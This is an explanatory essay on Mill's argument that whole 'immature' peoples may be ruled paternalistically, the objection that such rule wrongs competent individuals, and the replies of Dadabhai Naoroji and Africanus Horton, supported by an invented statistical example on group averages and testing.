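# Attributing immaturity to whole peoples rather than to individuals

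## The argument that a whole people is not yet of age

In the nineteenth century, European empires governed hundreds of millions of people who had no vote and had never agreed to foreign rule. One defence of this rule was that the subject peoples were not yet competent to govern themselves, so ruling them without their consent benefited them, as a guardian benefits a child by managing its affairs. But every large population contains people of very different abilities. British India had lawyers, administrators, scholars and educated critics of the empire such as Dadabhai Naoroji, who later sat in the House of Commons. Could a judgment about "the people" of India justify ruling a man like him? That depends partly on whether the judgment was accurate, and partly on how a judgment about a group applies to its individual members.

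The best-known short version of the argument is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). It takes up part of one paragraph and is an exception to the book's main thesis that nobody may force adults to do things for their own good.

### Paternalism and competence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with another's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes the interference will benefit them. An example is a rule against swimming at a public beach when no lifeguard is on duty, if its only purpose is to keep swimmers from drowning and the swimmers would rather take the risk.

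"Without consent" is slightly wider than "against their will", because a person who has never heard of a measure neither accepts nor refuses it. Many cultivators in a colony may never have heard of much of what its government did, while a critic who published his objections knew of the measures he opposed and refused them.

The condition about motive excludes many restrictions. Quarantining a traveller to stop an infection from spreading is not paternalism, even if the traveller also gains, because the aim is to protect other people. A tax imposed to enrich the ruler is not paternalism either. Governments often have more than one reason for the same law, and the encyclopedia entry does not settle how to classify such cases. So two people can disagree about whether an imperial policy was paternalist before they even consider whether it was justified.

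Competence is the ability to make a given kind of decision well enough to be left to make it. A twelve-year-old may be competent to choose her own clothes but not to take out a mortgage, so calling someone "competent" is incomplete without specifying the kind of decision. Competence is also a threshold, and someone who chooses worse than an expert would can still be well above it. Even if British officials would govern India better than Indians, it would not follow that Indians were incompetent to govern it.

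Soft paternalism is paternalism toward a person whose choice is not competent or not voluntary. In the usual example, which comes from Mill, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and a bystander who has no time or common language to warn him holds him back to find out whether he knows of the danger. Hard paternalism is paternalism toward a person whose choice is competent and voluntary, as when the law fines a motorcyclist who knows the risk of riding without a helmet and chooses to take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the two names for views about what is permissible, but the distinction still depends on whether the choice is competent and voluntary. Its soft paternalist would let the man cross once it is clear that he understands the danger, while its hard paternalist would sometimes still stop him.

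### Mill's exception

The main thesis of *On Liberty* is that others may use force against a member of a civilised community, against his will, only to prevent harm to other people. His own good is a reason to argue or plead with him, but it is never enough to justify compelling him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, Mill gives two explicit reasons for rejecting paternalism: politicians will use a licence to interfere for their own ends, and even well-meaning rulers will misjudge what is good for people, because each person is a more reliable judge of his own good than they are. The entry points out that neither reason counts against interference that does benefit the person. It finds a firmer basis for rejecting paternalism in Mill's view that making one's own choices is a large part of happiness.

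Mill then limits the doctrine to people "in the maturity of their faculties", which excludes children and young people below the legal age of adulthood. He excludes societies he calls "backward" on the same ground, because there "the race itself may be considered as in its nonage". Nonage is the legal term for the years before a person comes of age. "Race" need not mean biological stock here. Chiu and Taylor, in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* (2011), cite scholarship denying that Mill's support for colonial rule rested on a belief that subject peoples were intrinsically inferior.

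Mill permits despotism in such societies on two conditions: the ruler must aim at the people's improvement, and the means must actually bring it about. Once people can improve through free and equal discussion, nobody may compel them for their own good, only for the security of others. Mill adds that all the nations his book is concerned with reached this stage long ago, so the exception does not reduce his English readers' liberty. Chiu and Taylor describe the despot he has in mind as a parent whose rule is legitimate only if it works toward bringing itself to an end. Elsewhere, Mill set out at length the conditions a people must meet before it can govern itself.

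In 1858 the British Crown took over the government of India from the East India Company, a chartered trading company that had come to govern much of the subcontinent. In 1859 the Crown ruled through a secretary of state in London and a viceroy in Calcutta, with no elected Indian legislature. Mill had joined the Company as a clerk in 1823. He rose to high office there over the next thirty-five years, as Alexander Brady recounts in his introduction to *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XVIII* (1977).

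### The argument in steps

Without its period vocabulary, the argument is short.

1. Liberty presupposes competence. Others may not rule a competent person for that person's own good, but they may rule an incompetent person in this way, provided that their rule aims at improvement and achieves it.
2. This people lacks competence.
3. So others may rule the members of this people for their own good, without their consent.

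Step 1 is about persons, and so is step 3. Step 2 is about a people, and there are two ways to take it.

"This people is immature" can mean that all or most of its members are immature (the distributive reading) or that the society's institutions or joint capacities are, such as its courts or its habits of acting together (the collective reading). If a ship's crew is exhausted, the sailors are tired, but an orchestra can be badly balanced even if every player in it is excellent.

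Suppose a people consists of 1,000 adults, all of them incompetent in the relevant decisions. Step 1 then applies to each of them, and so does the conclusion. If only 950 are incompetent, the conclusion follows only for those 950. Under step 1, others may not rule the remaining 50 for their own good, because those 50 are competent. A ruler who knows only the proportion also cannot tell whether any particular person is competent.

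Suppose finally that the claim is collective, for example that the courts are corrupt and the districts cannot cooperate. Nothing yet follows about any of the 1,000, because step 1 does not cover institutions. A defender of the argument can add the premise that where institutions are immature, outsiders may rule even competent people. That premise may be defensible, but it needs its own support. The comparison with children does not provide it, because adults take charge of each small child on the grounds that that particular child is incompetent. So the conclusion about every member follows directly only from the strongest distributive claim, that every member is incompetent.

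Mill's texts can be read as attributing immaturity either to each member of a people or to the society as a whole. In *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations* he argues that civilised states need not treat "barbarians" by the ordinary rules of international morality, because barbarians will not reciprocate: "their minds are not capable of so great an effort". This is a claim about the members, and he makes no exceptions. It is mainly a reason for other states to protect themselves, but he then adds a paternalist reason, that conquest by foreigners is likely to be for such nations' benefit. In his essay "Civilization", however, as Chiu and Taylor note, he defines barbarism by a scattered population, a hunting and gathering economy and an anarchic lack of cooperation. A scattered population and a lack of cooperation are features of a group rather than of any one person. The test in *On Liberty*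 is harder to place, because it involves both openness to persuasion, which is a trait of an individual mind, and free and equal discussion, which a society has or lacks.

The philosopher Alan Ryan held that Mill was distinguishing between whole societies. In a passage quoted in *Representative Democracy and Colonial Inspirations* (Lederman, 2021), Ryan concedes that modern readers may find it hard to accept a distinction that puts the most ignorant Englishmen on one side and the best-educated subject of Akbar, the sixteenth-century Mughal emperor, on the other, but he insists that this is the distinction Mill had in mind. Lederman thinks the contrast is too simple. He cites an 1829 letter in which Mill wrote of millions in Britain still sunk in brutal ignorance and prejudice, and he argues that Mill came to see Britain as a mixed society, part highly civilised and part hardly civilised,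 which needed a form of government to suit.

If Lederman is right, the strongest distributive claim faces a more serious objection than Ryan's remark suggests. If the exception really rested on personal incompetence, it should cover the ignorant Englishman but not the learned subject of Akbar. Mill drew neither conclusion. For Britain, he wanted representative institutions that gave the better educated more weight, and he left the private liberty of the uneducated unchanged. For "barbarians", he prescribed rule by one despot over everyone.

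### The group-heterogeneity objection

The group-heterogeneity objection concerns a ruler who governs every member of a group without consent and justifies this by the group's incapacity, even though some members are competent to make the decisions that the ruler takes away from them. According to the objection, the ruler wrongs those members because the justification is untrue of them. The same rule that may be soft paternalism toward an incompetent member is hard paternalism toward a competent member who rejects it, and Mill's own principle forbids hard paternalism.

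This objection is narrower than many that critics have made against empire. Someone who raises it can grant that nine members in ten are incompetent and that the ruler is honest, so it differs from the replies that the people was never immature and that colonial governments served themselves. But by itself, the objection gives no reason to oppose foreign rule over those nine.

Uday Mehta argued in *Liberalism and Empire* (1999), according to Chiu and Taylor, that Mill let "collective histories" settle the rights and privileges of colonial subjects and so lost sight of the individual. Chiu and Taylor defend Mill against the accusation that his imperialism was crude. They reconstruct his detailed theory of how a despot might lead a society by stages toward self-government, and they show that he refused to extend despotism to other groups his contemporaries disapproved of. For example, he opposed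 forcing the Mormons to give up polygamy and recommended sending missionaries to argue with them. They attribute this to his belief that Mormons, like women, were open to persuasion, and that despotism is for people whom persuasion cannot reach.

That explanation makes his position more consistent, but it also strengthens the objection. If people are exempt because they are open to persuasion, then a colonial subject who reads official reports and answers them in print has shown that openness about as well as anyone could. The theory of stages explains why despotism should end when a people matures, but it gives no obvious reason to keep a person who matured sooner under despotism.

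A defender of the argument might accept that the judgment is mistaken about some people but deny that it treats them unjustly, since every general rule fits some people badly. The age of majority holds back some seventeen-year-olds who could manage their own affairs, and few people think that makes the law unjust. The parallel is imperfect because a minor comes of age on a known date, regardless of other minors' abilities. Mill sets no date for the end of a society's nonage, and a competent member must wait until enough of the others have matured, which may not happen in that member's lifetime.

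Another reply is that the ruler restricts competent members for the sake of the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls paternalism "impure" when the class of people restricted is larger than the class protected, as when a state stops manufacturers from making cigarettes in order to protect smokers. Colonial rule might have had this form, with the educated few giving up self-government so that others could have a guardian. But then the ruler is no longer claiming that the educated few are incompetent, and owes them a justification for restricting them for other people's benefit.

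The objection applies first to the distributive reading, because one competent member refutes the claim that all are incompetent. The claim that most are incompetent survives, but it does not support a conclusion about each member. The collective reading avoids this objection, because an immature society can contain mature people. However, anyone who adopts it still has to explain how a defect in institutions justifies denying liberty to a person who does not share that defect.

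Whether the objection defeats the whole argument depends on questions that logic alone does not settle. How much can a ruler infer about one person from what is true of most? Could colonial governments have identified the competent by examination or exemption, and would that have answered the complaint or only replaced it with a similar one? If educated critics were untypical of their people, did that weaken their claim to govern themselves, or only their claim to speak for others? Can a society be immature when its members are not? And when, if ever, may a blanket rule, which treats all members of a group alike without assessing any of them, cover people it does not fit?

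## How Dadabhai Naoroji and Africanus Horton answered collective judgments

Some educated Indians and Africans replied in print to what European writers said about their peoples. Dadabhai Naoroji answered one such writer in London in 1866, before the learned society that had heard the writer's paper six weeks earlier. James Africanus Horton, a West African army doctor, published a book in 1868 that defended Africans against racial theories and discussed how West African countries could govern themselves. Both men argued that the usual judgment of their people was false, although each could have claimed only to be an exception to it.

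### Naoroji and Crawfurd

Naoroji (1825–1917) was a Parsi, from a small community in western India whose Zoroastrian ancestors came from Persia. The historian Dinyar Patel writes in *Dadabhai Naoroji* that free schooling from the Bombay Native Education Society lifted him out of poverty. In 1827 a public meeting in Bombay had resolved to found professorships in the English language and in European arts and sciences, and expressed the hope that Indians would one day be qualified to hold them. In the mid-1850s the Board of Education gave Naoroji the chair of mathematics and natural philosophy at Elphinstone College. *The First Indian Member of the Imperial Parliament*, a collection his admirers printed in Madras in 1892, quotes the Board's report recalling that hope, and describes him as the first Indian professor anywhere in India.

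Naoroji left for England in 1855 as a partner in the first Indian trading firm there. He later ran his own firm in the City of London and taught Gujarati at University College. In 1874 he became chief minister of the princely state of Baroda. Patel credits him with the first estimate of India's income per head, about £2 a year. He campaigned for decades to open the Indian Civil Service to Indians.

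Naoroji's opponent in 1866 was John Crawfurd, the president of the Ethnological Society of London. Crawfurd was a Scottish physician who had worked for the East India Company for twenty years, much of that time as an administrator and diplomat in South-East Asia. Ince (2021), in *Deprovincializing Racial Capitalism*, describes him as a radical reformer who in the 1820s and 1830s attacked the Company's despotic powers and objected to the exclusion of Indians from positions of trust in their own country. Yet he admired Chinese emigrants, despised Indian peasants, and judged how civilised different groups were by their labourers' wages. He also believed that mankind had several separate origins. BiblioAsia's *The Malay Peninsula in John Crawfurd's Ideas on Ethnology and World History* warns that later writers have often quoted him out of context. Still, his career shows that a person can think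 poorly of a people as a whole and want its able members in office.

Crawfurd read his paper on the European and Asiatic races on 14 February 1866. He argued that peoples differ so much in intellect, morals and physique that they must have separate origins. According to Naoroji, Crawfurd held that the Indian student falls far behind the European at eighteen and never catches up. He also held that in Europe integrity is most common among the educated, whereas among the more civilised Asian peoples, such as the Persians, Hindus and Chinese, the lack of it "pervades all classes". He conceded that the Burmese and the Malays, whom he thought less civilised, told the truth.

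Anyone arguing that a people lacks competence needs evidence about its intellect and character. Crawfurd offered some, although none of it was about who should govern India. His words about "all classes" also go further than a claim about averages, because if dishonesty runs through every class, an educated Indian cannot cite his education as a reason to be treated differently.

### The reply of 27 March 1866

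In *The European and Asiatic races*, Naoroji began by explaining why Englishmen had concluded that Indian youths were incapable of progress after eighteen. When English schools first opened in India, he said, most boys stayed only until they had learned enough English for a post in a government office. Early marriage also cut schooling short, because many pupils were fathers with families to support before they were twenty. After school they lived among people no better educated than they were, and could not continue their studies. Englishmen saw that these youths stopped progressing but did not understand why.

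Naoroji answered this by citing Calcutta University, where more than 1,200 candidates had recently sought entrance, 447 had sat the first examination and 120 had applied to take the B.A. He also drew on his ten years of teaching at Elphinstone and ten further years of observation. The Calcutta figures show that many Indians now continued their studies, but not how well they did compared with Europeans of the same age, which was the point in dispute. His teaching experience is better evidence on that point, though it is only one man's.

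He explained the reputation for lying in a similar way. British officials met many Indians around the law courts, where some men sold false testimony for a living. Judges often knew too little of the local language to catch them, and badly paid court staff took bribes, so perjury worked and more people tried it. A made-up example shows how misleading it can be to judge a people from its courts. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, of whom 20 are professional false witnesses who each testify 50 times a year, while everyone else together testifies 500 times. Two-thirds of the 1,500 testimonies the judge hears each year are false, although only one adult in 500 is a professional liar.

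Naoroji answered the charge against educated Indians with what he called a direct contradiction. He said that, from his acquaintance with educated Indians in the Bombay Presidency, integrity was most common among them, just as Crawfurd had said of educated Europeans. He thought the mistake arose because Englishmen confused the educated with the many young men who could speak and write English but had not had much education. An employer who disliked his clerk's conduct might then draw conclusions about graduates from it.

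Much of the paper consists of counterexamples. Crawfurd had belittled Asian literature and claimed that no scholar had ever ventured to translate the *Shahnameh*, the Persian national epic, into a European language. Naoroji replied that Julius Mohl had already published four volumes of text and French translation, and that a fifth was nearly ready. His long list of people of whom any nation could be proud included the ancient Sanskrit grammarian Panini, Confucius, Akbar and the Persian poet Hafiz. On honesty, he cited evidence that British officials had given to parliamentary committees in 1853 and 1858, and described how Indian merchants made large deals with no record except an entry in the seller's books.

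Naoroji granted that Indians and Europeans differed in some ways, and he attributed the differences to climate, institutions, schooling and history. His best examples compare groups that Crawfurd could hardly call separate races. Gujarati-speaking Hindus had a large foreign trade and their Marathi-speaking neighbours had almost none, a difference he attributed largely to Gujarat's old commercial links with Arabia. In the Konkan, a coastal region of western India, Muslims and Hindus shared a language, an appearance and, he said, an ancestry. Yet Hindus crowded into the English schools, while fewer than half a dozen Muslims attended them. If that continued long enough, the two groups would differ so much that Crawfurd's method would count them as separate races.

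Naoroji used the Persians to present Crawfurd with a dilemma. The ancient Persians prized truthfulness, according to Greek sources and their own scriptures. If modern Persians are also truthful, Crawfurd's description of them is wrong. If they are not, one people's character has changed over time, so a difference in character does not prove a difference in race.

Naoroji also objected to Crawfurd's choice of comparisons. Crawfurd had compared old Asian civilisation with modern European civilisation and all its machinery. Naoroji likened this to matching an unarmed man with one who has an Armstrong gun, a new type of artillery, and concluding that the second man is braver. Crawfurd had also moved the Phoenicians, the Jews and the Mamelukes to the European side when they seemed to upset his argument, and no achievement by an Asian people could count against his view if he could reclassify every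 exception.

### The Parsee gentleman

Naoroji parodied collective judgments by reporting the opinions of "a Parsee gentleman" who had lived in England for nearly eight years. Disgusted with sweeping charges against Indians, the gentleman had studied the English as Englishmen studied India. He had noticed false advertisements, fraudulent companies, goods that did not match their samples, and workmen who took longer when paid by time than by the job. He had read police reports and accounts of election corruption. He had seen landladies and servants pilfer, and Englishmen behave politely until they had what they wanted. He concluded that the English were the most hypocritical, selfish and unprincipled of peoples, who worshipped only gold and would find good reasons for extracting it from human blood if it were discovered there.

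Naoroji said he did not see how anyone could reject the gentleman's conclusion about the English if Crawfurd's evidence proved his case about Indians. He added that people in Bombay had already used this method. When he and others set out to open girls' schools there about sixteen years earlier, their opponents cited the supposed immorality of English society as proof of what happens when women can read and write.

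The argument is a sound reductio. The audience would not accept that a list of frauds and scandals settles the character of the English, so it could not consistently accept that a similar list settles the character of Indians. Naoroji also explained why people had missed this. He said that they at once condemned an Indian's wrong act as innate in Indians, but treated similar acts by Europeans as "only individual delinquencies".

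### How far the reply reaches

The parody discredits the kind of evidence Crawfurd used. It gives no reason to think that Indians were honest, able or fit to govern themselves, or that the English were thieves. A critic with better evidence, say from a fair sample of students of the same age and schooling, could have repeated Crawfurd's claim, and the parody would not have applied. Naoroji seems to have known this, since he told the Society that the case against the natives of India was at worst doubtful, and that Crawfurd's conclusion "may be right or wrong" but the evidence for it was insufficient and defective.

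How much that matters depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the general rule of *On Liberty*, a ruler who claims that adults are incompetent has to prove it, and his claim fails if his evidence is worthless. But a ruler who regards guardianship as the normal condition of a "backward" people will ask that people to prove its maturity, and will treat any doubt as a reason to carry on as before. The rule about adults is the better starting point, because being wrongly ruled is a serious injury and a people has no obvious way to prove its general competence.

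Naoroji doubted the collective blame, but he also answered much of it with collective praise. He claimed that Hindus are truthful, that their merchants are famously honest, and that Indians in general are as able and as good as any other people. Some of his evidence is no better than Crawfurd's. He cited the Greek geographer Strabo on the truthfulness of the Hindus, but dismissed Strabo's remark that Hindu wives were chaste only when compelled as a hasty conclusion from partial observation. He also quoted pages of Hindu law against false witness, although a law against perjury is evidence of what legislators condemned and very weak evidence of what people did. The praise helps show that the testimony conflicts, but it cannot establish that Indians in general were honest, and like the accusation, it attributes a single character to all of them.

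Naoroji also conceded that the modern Englishman was superior to the modern Hindu in mental development, public spirit, science and the arts, but he said this was because centuries of foreign rule and oppression had ground the Hindu down. He hoped that British rule "rightly administered" would restore India to its former position. His explanation defeats a theory of innate inferiority, but Mill's argument for despotism did not depend on such a theory. A defender of Mill could accept Naoroji's explanation and reply that a people held back by circumstances is just the kind that needs a guardian.

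Naoroji's later work answers such judgments with the idea of a "moral drain". As Patel describes it, Britons held the senior posts in government and business, so Indians could not acquire the experience those posts require. On this account, foreign rule helps produce the incapacity that is supposed to justify it, and more years of the same rule will not cure it. This is a strong reply to rulers who promise improvement, since Mill himself made improvement a condition of legitimate despotism.

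In his 1866 paper, Naoroji did not fully state the group-heterogeneity objection. He mostly denied that the judgment was true of Indians. He did not ask what a ruler would owe the honest and educated minority if it were true of the majority.

### Lord Salisbury's remark and the Finsbury election

Twenty years later, in 1886, Naoroji became a test case himself when he stood for Parliament as a Liberal in Holborn. He lost, and in 1888 a disputed meeting of local Liberals adopted him for the neighbouring seat of Central Finsbury. On 30 November that year Lord Salisbury, the Conservative prime minister, explained in a speech in Edinburgh why his party's majority at a Holborn by-election was smaller than in 1886. He said that in 1886 the Conservative had faced a black man, and he doubted whether "a British constituency will elect a black man to represent them". *Lord Salisbury's Black Man* (Chowdharay-Best,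 1991) gives the passage in full. Salisbury added that he was speaking colloquially and that the colour was "not exactly black", but that Naoroji was in any case a man of another race and very unlikely to represent an English community.

Readers still disagree about his intention. Chowdharay-Best finds no real reason to think he meant an attack, and a letter to The Spectator, *Native prejudice* (1991), suggests that the voters' prejudice exasperated him. On either reading, he was predicting how voters would behave and said nothing about whether Naoroji could do the job.

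The remark caused an uproar, and within a week an MP asked in the Commons about the excitement in India over it (Hansard, *HC Deb 06 December 1888 vol 331 cc1247-9*). William Gladstone, the Liberal leader, complained that the description was absurd when applied to Naoroji and that it expressed contempt for a majority of the Queen's subjects. Some newspapers preferred the first complaint. The *Bradford Observer* wrote after the election that Naoroji's skin was as white as Salisbury's. This was friendly, but it defended Naoroji only by excluding him from the despised group, which did nothing for Indians with darker skin.

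Some Liberals shared Salisbury's forecast. In August 1888 *The Star*, a Liberal London paper, declared that Naoroji would be badly beaten (reprinted in Patel, *Naoroji in the News*). It warned that opponents of self-government for India would then point to his rejection by a London constituency. In January 1891 a local paper that favoured a rival Liberal called for "England for the English" and gave Naoroji no chance of winning.

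On 6 July 1892 Naoroji won by 2,959 votes to 2,956. An official recount raised the majority from three to five, and his opponent, Captain Penton, withdrew his petition against the result.

Salisbury had doubted that any British constituency would yet elect such a candidate, and a single election was enough to prove him wrong. It did not disprove his milder statement that such a result was very unlikely, since unlikely results sometimes occur. *The Times* took this milder view when it called the result an experiment that could not be frequently repeated.

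The election is weaker evidence about competence. If two of Naoroji's voters had chosen Penton, the original count would have gone the other way without any change in Naoroji's ability. *The Star* was right to expect that people would treat his defeat as a verdict on Indians, but either result would have been evidence mainly about Finsbury. His work by then as a professor, a merchant and a critic of Indian finance is better evidence of his ability. That record refutes any claim that no Indian was competent in public affairs, but it does not show how many others were. A defender of empire could concede Naoroji's competence and still say that most Indians were unready.

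Other commentators denied that Naoroji was an example of a successful Indian. *The First Indian Member of the Imperial Parliament* reprints a comment from *The Spectator* that a Parsi was "no more a representative of Indians" than a member of a small Christian sect would be of the Ottomans. *St. Stephen's Review* thought choosing him slightly less ridiculous than choosing a Bengali. Naoroji's fitness to govern himself did not depend on whether he could speak for other Indians, though that is a fair question. The argument for despotism covered Parsis in British India as well as Hindus and Muslims. A writer who counts Parsis as Indians when justifying British rule, and as foreigners when one of them succeeds, does what Naoroji had accused Crawfurd of doing with the Phoenicians.

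### Africanus Horton and the requirements of self-government

James Africanus Beale Horton (1835–1883) was born in Sierra Leone to parents of Igbo descent. The British chose him to train as an army medical officer, and he studied at King's College London and at Edinburgh. He then returned to West Africa, where he wrote on the region's medical topography and called for health reforms. His best-known book, *West African Countries and Peoples, British and Native* (1868), covered more than medicine.

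In 1865 a committee of the House of Commons had recommended self-government in West Africa, so Horton, unlike Naoroji, could adopt a goal that came from the rulers' own Parliament and discuss how to reach it. The full title of his book includes both the "requirements necessary for establishing that self government" and "a vindication of the African race". Sonderegger (2021), in *„Revolutionäres 1868“?*, presents him as a modern political thinker who paid unusually close attention to actual conditions in West Africa.

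The "vindication" in Horton's title responds to theories that Africans are inferior by nature, which, if true, would make any promise of self-government empty. The "requirements" in the title are what a country needs to run its own affairs. A person can reject the racial theories completely and still think that a country needs institutions it does not yet have, so Horton could defend Africans' capacities without claiming that every West African country was ready to govern itself at once.

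Horton's career, like Naoroji's, was a counterexample to the racial theories, but defenders of those theories could dismiss it in the same way, by saying that British officials had picked out an exceptional man and British universities had trained him. A programme for whole countries does not depend on how typical its author is. A writer who names requirements for self-rule gives a people something more definite to aim at than "maturity", but also concedes that they must meet those requirements before ruling themselves. A colonial power that judges whether the requirements have been met can keep finding that they have not.

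## What a group average says about a person

Naoroji and Horton rejected European writers' views of their own peoples. But even if a fair survey had found most Indians incompetent in public affairs, a ruler who relied on it would still have to justify treating any individual Indian as incompetent.

Someone who treats a woman as incompetent because most of her group are immature relies on two claims. The first is that if 90 per cent of the group are immature, there is a 90 per cent chance that she is. This is sound as long as he knows nothing else about her. The second is that a 90 per cent chance justifies treating her as incompetent. No proportion can establish this by itself, because it depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. For example, a 90 per cent chance that a mushroom is edible is a good reason to take it home for identification, but not to eat it.

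Economists call this kind of reasoning statistical discrimination. Scholes (2014), in *You Are Not Worth the Risk*, describes it as using a group statistic as a proxy for information about an individual. In her example, an employer who can interview only five of twelve good applicants has read that smokers are on average less productive, and considers dropping the two who smoke. The employer need not dislike smokers, and may accept that one of the two could be the best worker. A colonial official could reason this way without despising anyone, so his lack of prejudice would not show that his inference was good.

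### An invented population

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an adult needs to score 100 points on a scale to count as competent in public affairs. A population has 250 million adults, and their scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds score within 15 points of the mean.

If the mean is 95, 36.9 per cent of the adults, or about 92 million people, reach 100. If the mean is 70, only 2.3 per cent, or about 5.7 million, do. "Most of this people are incompetent" is true in both cases, although there are sixteen times as many competent adults with the higher mean.

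Comparing a subject people's average with that of its rulers can also mislead. Suppose the ruling nation has 20 million adults, a mean of 100 and the same spread. Half of its adults then fall short, leaving 10 million who are competent. The subject people, with a mean of 95, has about nine times as many. An adult picked at random from the subject people outscores one picked at random from the ruling nation about 41 per cent of the time.

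The government can exclude everyone from political decisions, admit everyone, or test each person. Suppose the test is right for 90 per cent of competent people and 90 per cent of incompetent people. The mistakes, in millions of people, would then be:

| Policy | Mean 95: wrongly excluded | Mean 95: wrongly admitted | Mean 70: wrongly excluded | Mean 70: wrongly admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude everyone | 92.4 | 0 | 5.7 | 0 |
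| Test each person | 9.2 | 15.8 | 0.6 | 24.4 |
| Admit everyone | 0 | 157.6 | 0 | 244.3 |

The test is wrong about 10 per cent of adults, or 25 million people, whatever the mean. With a mean of 95, blanket exclusion is wrong about 92 million, so the test is far better. With a mean of 70, blanket exclusion is wrong about only 5.7 million, and the test makes more than four times as many mistakes. Nearly all of these are wrongful admissions, because even a low error rate produces many mistakes among 244 million incompetent people. Nearly 30 million people pass the test, and only about 17 per cent of them are competent.

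These totals treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and they may not be. Let *p* be the share of the population that is competent. Let *s* be the test's sensitivity, the share of competent people who pass it, and *t* its specificity, the share of incompetent people who fail it. Blanket exclusion wrongly excludes a share *p* of the population. The test wrongly excludes only (1 − *s*)*p*, so it spares *sp*, at the price of wrongly admitting (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*). If one wrongful exclusion is as bad as *w* wrongful admissions, the test is better than blanket exclusion when

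*w* > (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*) / (*sp*).

With a mean of 70, the right-hand side is about 4.8. Someone who thinks that putting a competent adult under guardianship is five times as bad as leaving an incompetent adult without it should therefore prefer the test, even though it makes 25 million mistakes. With a mean of 95, the right-hand side is about 0.19, so the test is better even for someone who thinks wrongful admissions are several times worse than wrongful exclusions. By the same reasoning, admitting everyone is better than testing when *w* is greater than *t*(1 − *p*) / ((1 − *s*)*p*), which is about 15 with a mean of 95 and about 387 with a mean of 70.

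### What the arithmetic concedes and what it omits

When competent people are rare and the only available test is mediocre, a blanket rule makes fewer mistakes than testing everyone. If wrongly excluding a competent person is about as bad as wrongly accepting an incompetent one, someone can favor the blanket rule without bigotry or bad logic. So the fact that some members of a group are competent does not by itself show that a government should have tested people individually.

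But the conclusion is sensitive to the mean. The test makes fewer total mistakes than blanket exclusion whenever more than 10 per cent of people are competent, which in this example requires a mean above about 81. A ruler would have to know whether the mean was nearer 78 or 84. No colonial government had such a measurement, and Crawfurd had only travellers' impressions and a theory about races.

The example also understates how accurate tests are, because it assumes that someone 40 points below the threshold is as likely to pass by mistake as someone one point below it. Most examinations err mainly near the pass mark. With a mean of 70, about 227 million adults score below 90. If the test passed none of them and still erred on a tenth of everyone else, it would wrongly admit about 1.7 million people and wrongly exclude 0.6 million. The total would be 2.3 million mistakes, compared with 5.7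 million under blanket exclusion.

A government can also test a person more than once. An adult drawn at random from the population with a mean of 70 has a 2.3 per cent chance of being competent. If the tests are 90 per cent accurate and err independently, passing one raises this chance to 17 per cent, passing a second to 65 per cent and passing a third to 94 per cent. Three exam papers set by the same examiner would not err independently, but several kinds of achievement might come closer to doing so. Naoroji had succeeded as a professor, a merchant and a public critic, and an official who knew this and still judged him by the average Indian would have been ignoring most of the evidence.

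Tests can also underrate people whose learning the examiner cannot judge, which is a particular problem when foreigners do the testing. Scholes describes an employer who sorts applications into two piles, one for colleges she knows to be good and the other for colleges she knows to be bad and foreign colleges she has never heard of. The graduates of the unfamiliar colleges may be just as able on average, but they lose only because she cannot read their credentials. A British examiner who could judge Latin but not Sanskrit or Persian would have had the same trouble with Indian scholars. His test would have had a lower sensitivity for them, meaning it would have missed more of the able ones, and their failures would have looked like evidence about their ability.

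The hardest part is setting the ratio *w*. The main principle of *On Liberty* forbids ruling a competent adult for his own good, however many incompetent people this would keep out of trouble, so someone who accepts that principle will not want a ratio. The defender can answer that political decisions affect other people, so wrongly admitting an incompetent voter harms his neighbours as well as himself. That is true, but preventing harm to others is a reason to keep a person from power over others, not to manage his private affairs for him. Another problem is that in a colony, the people who would set the ratio were the ones who governed for as long as the exclusion lasted.

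### Percentages and head counts

The 1901 Census of India classed only about one person in twenty as literate, roughly one male in ten and fewer than one female in a hundred. But the census covered about 294 million people, so some 15 million were literate, roughly as many people as lived in England and Wales in 1832. The claim that India was not ready to govern itself looks better supported by the percentage than by the count.

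Before the Reform Act of 1832, around one British adult in twenty could vote in parliamentary elections. Before the Reform Act of 1867, the share was still only about one in ten, since most working men and all women had no vote. England and Wales had little more than a million electors. Britain governed itself and an empire with an electorate that was about as small a share of its population as literate people were of India's, and there were far fewer British electors than literate Indians.

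The comparison is limited, partly because the dates differ by decades. The British franchise also depended mainly on property, so it does not show how many Britons were competent. Literacy is a poor measure of political judgment, since an illiterate cultivator may understand a land tax better than the clerk who records it.

The comparison does undermine the inference from "only a small share are qualified" to "foreigners should govern them all". In Britain, people who thought that only a small share were fit to vote concluded that those few should choose the government. Mill, in an essay of 1839, urged the middle class to govern on behalf of the working classes until the workers could safely vote, and did not suggest foreign rule. A defender of empire may reply that a narrow Indian electorate would have ruled in its own interest. British reformers made the same complaint about their own electorate,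 and their remedy was to widen it.

### Mill's rule about women

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill set out his view of when a low average justifies excluding a whole class of people. He wrote the book in 1861 but held it back until the suffrage campaign had created an audience for it, as Stefan Collini explains in his introduction to Mill and Taylor (1984), *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXI*.

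Nineteenth-century law and custom barred women from Parliament, the universities and most professions. Mill argued that anyone defending this had to claim that no women at all were fit for the highest work, and that the ablest women were inferior to the most mediocre men doing it. It was not enough to claim that women were less gifted than men on average, or that fewer women than men were fit for such work. If even a few women are fit, no opinion about women in general can justify laws that shut out those few.

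Mill's rule is much stricter than the formula above. With a mean of 70 and equal weights, the formula favours excluding everybody, but Mill's rule forbids it because 5.7 million people are fit.

He answered the worry about wrongful admissions by pointing out that competition, election or some other form of choice already decides which men obtain these positions. If the process keeps out unfit men, it will keep out unfit women too, and if it does not, an unfit woman is no worse than the unfit men it lets in. So opening the competition to women requires no new test and no lower standard. At worst, fewer women than men will succeed. He added that no society has enough able people to turn some of them away, and that turning able women away is unjust to them.

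Mill argued that everyone is owed a voice in choosing their rulers as a means of self-protection, including people who will never be fit to govern. On this view, voting requires much less competence than holding office.

### Plural voting, and India

Mill wanted nearly every adult to have a vote and the better educated to have several. In *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform* (1859) he sketched a scale based on occupation: one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, perhaps three for a foreman, three or four for a farmer, manufacturer or trader, and five or six for a lawyer, doctor or clergyman.

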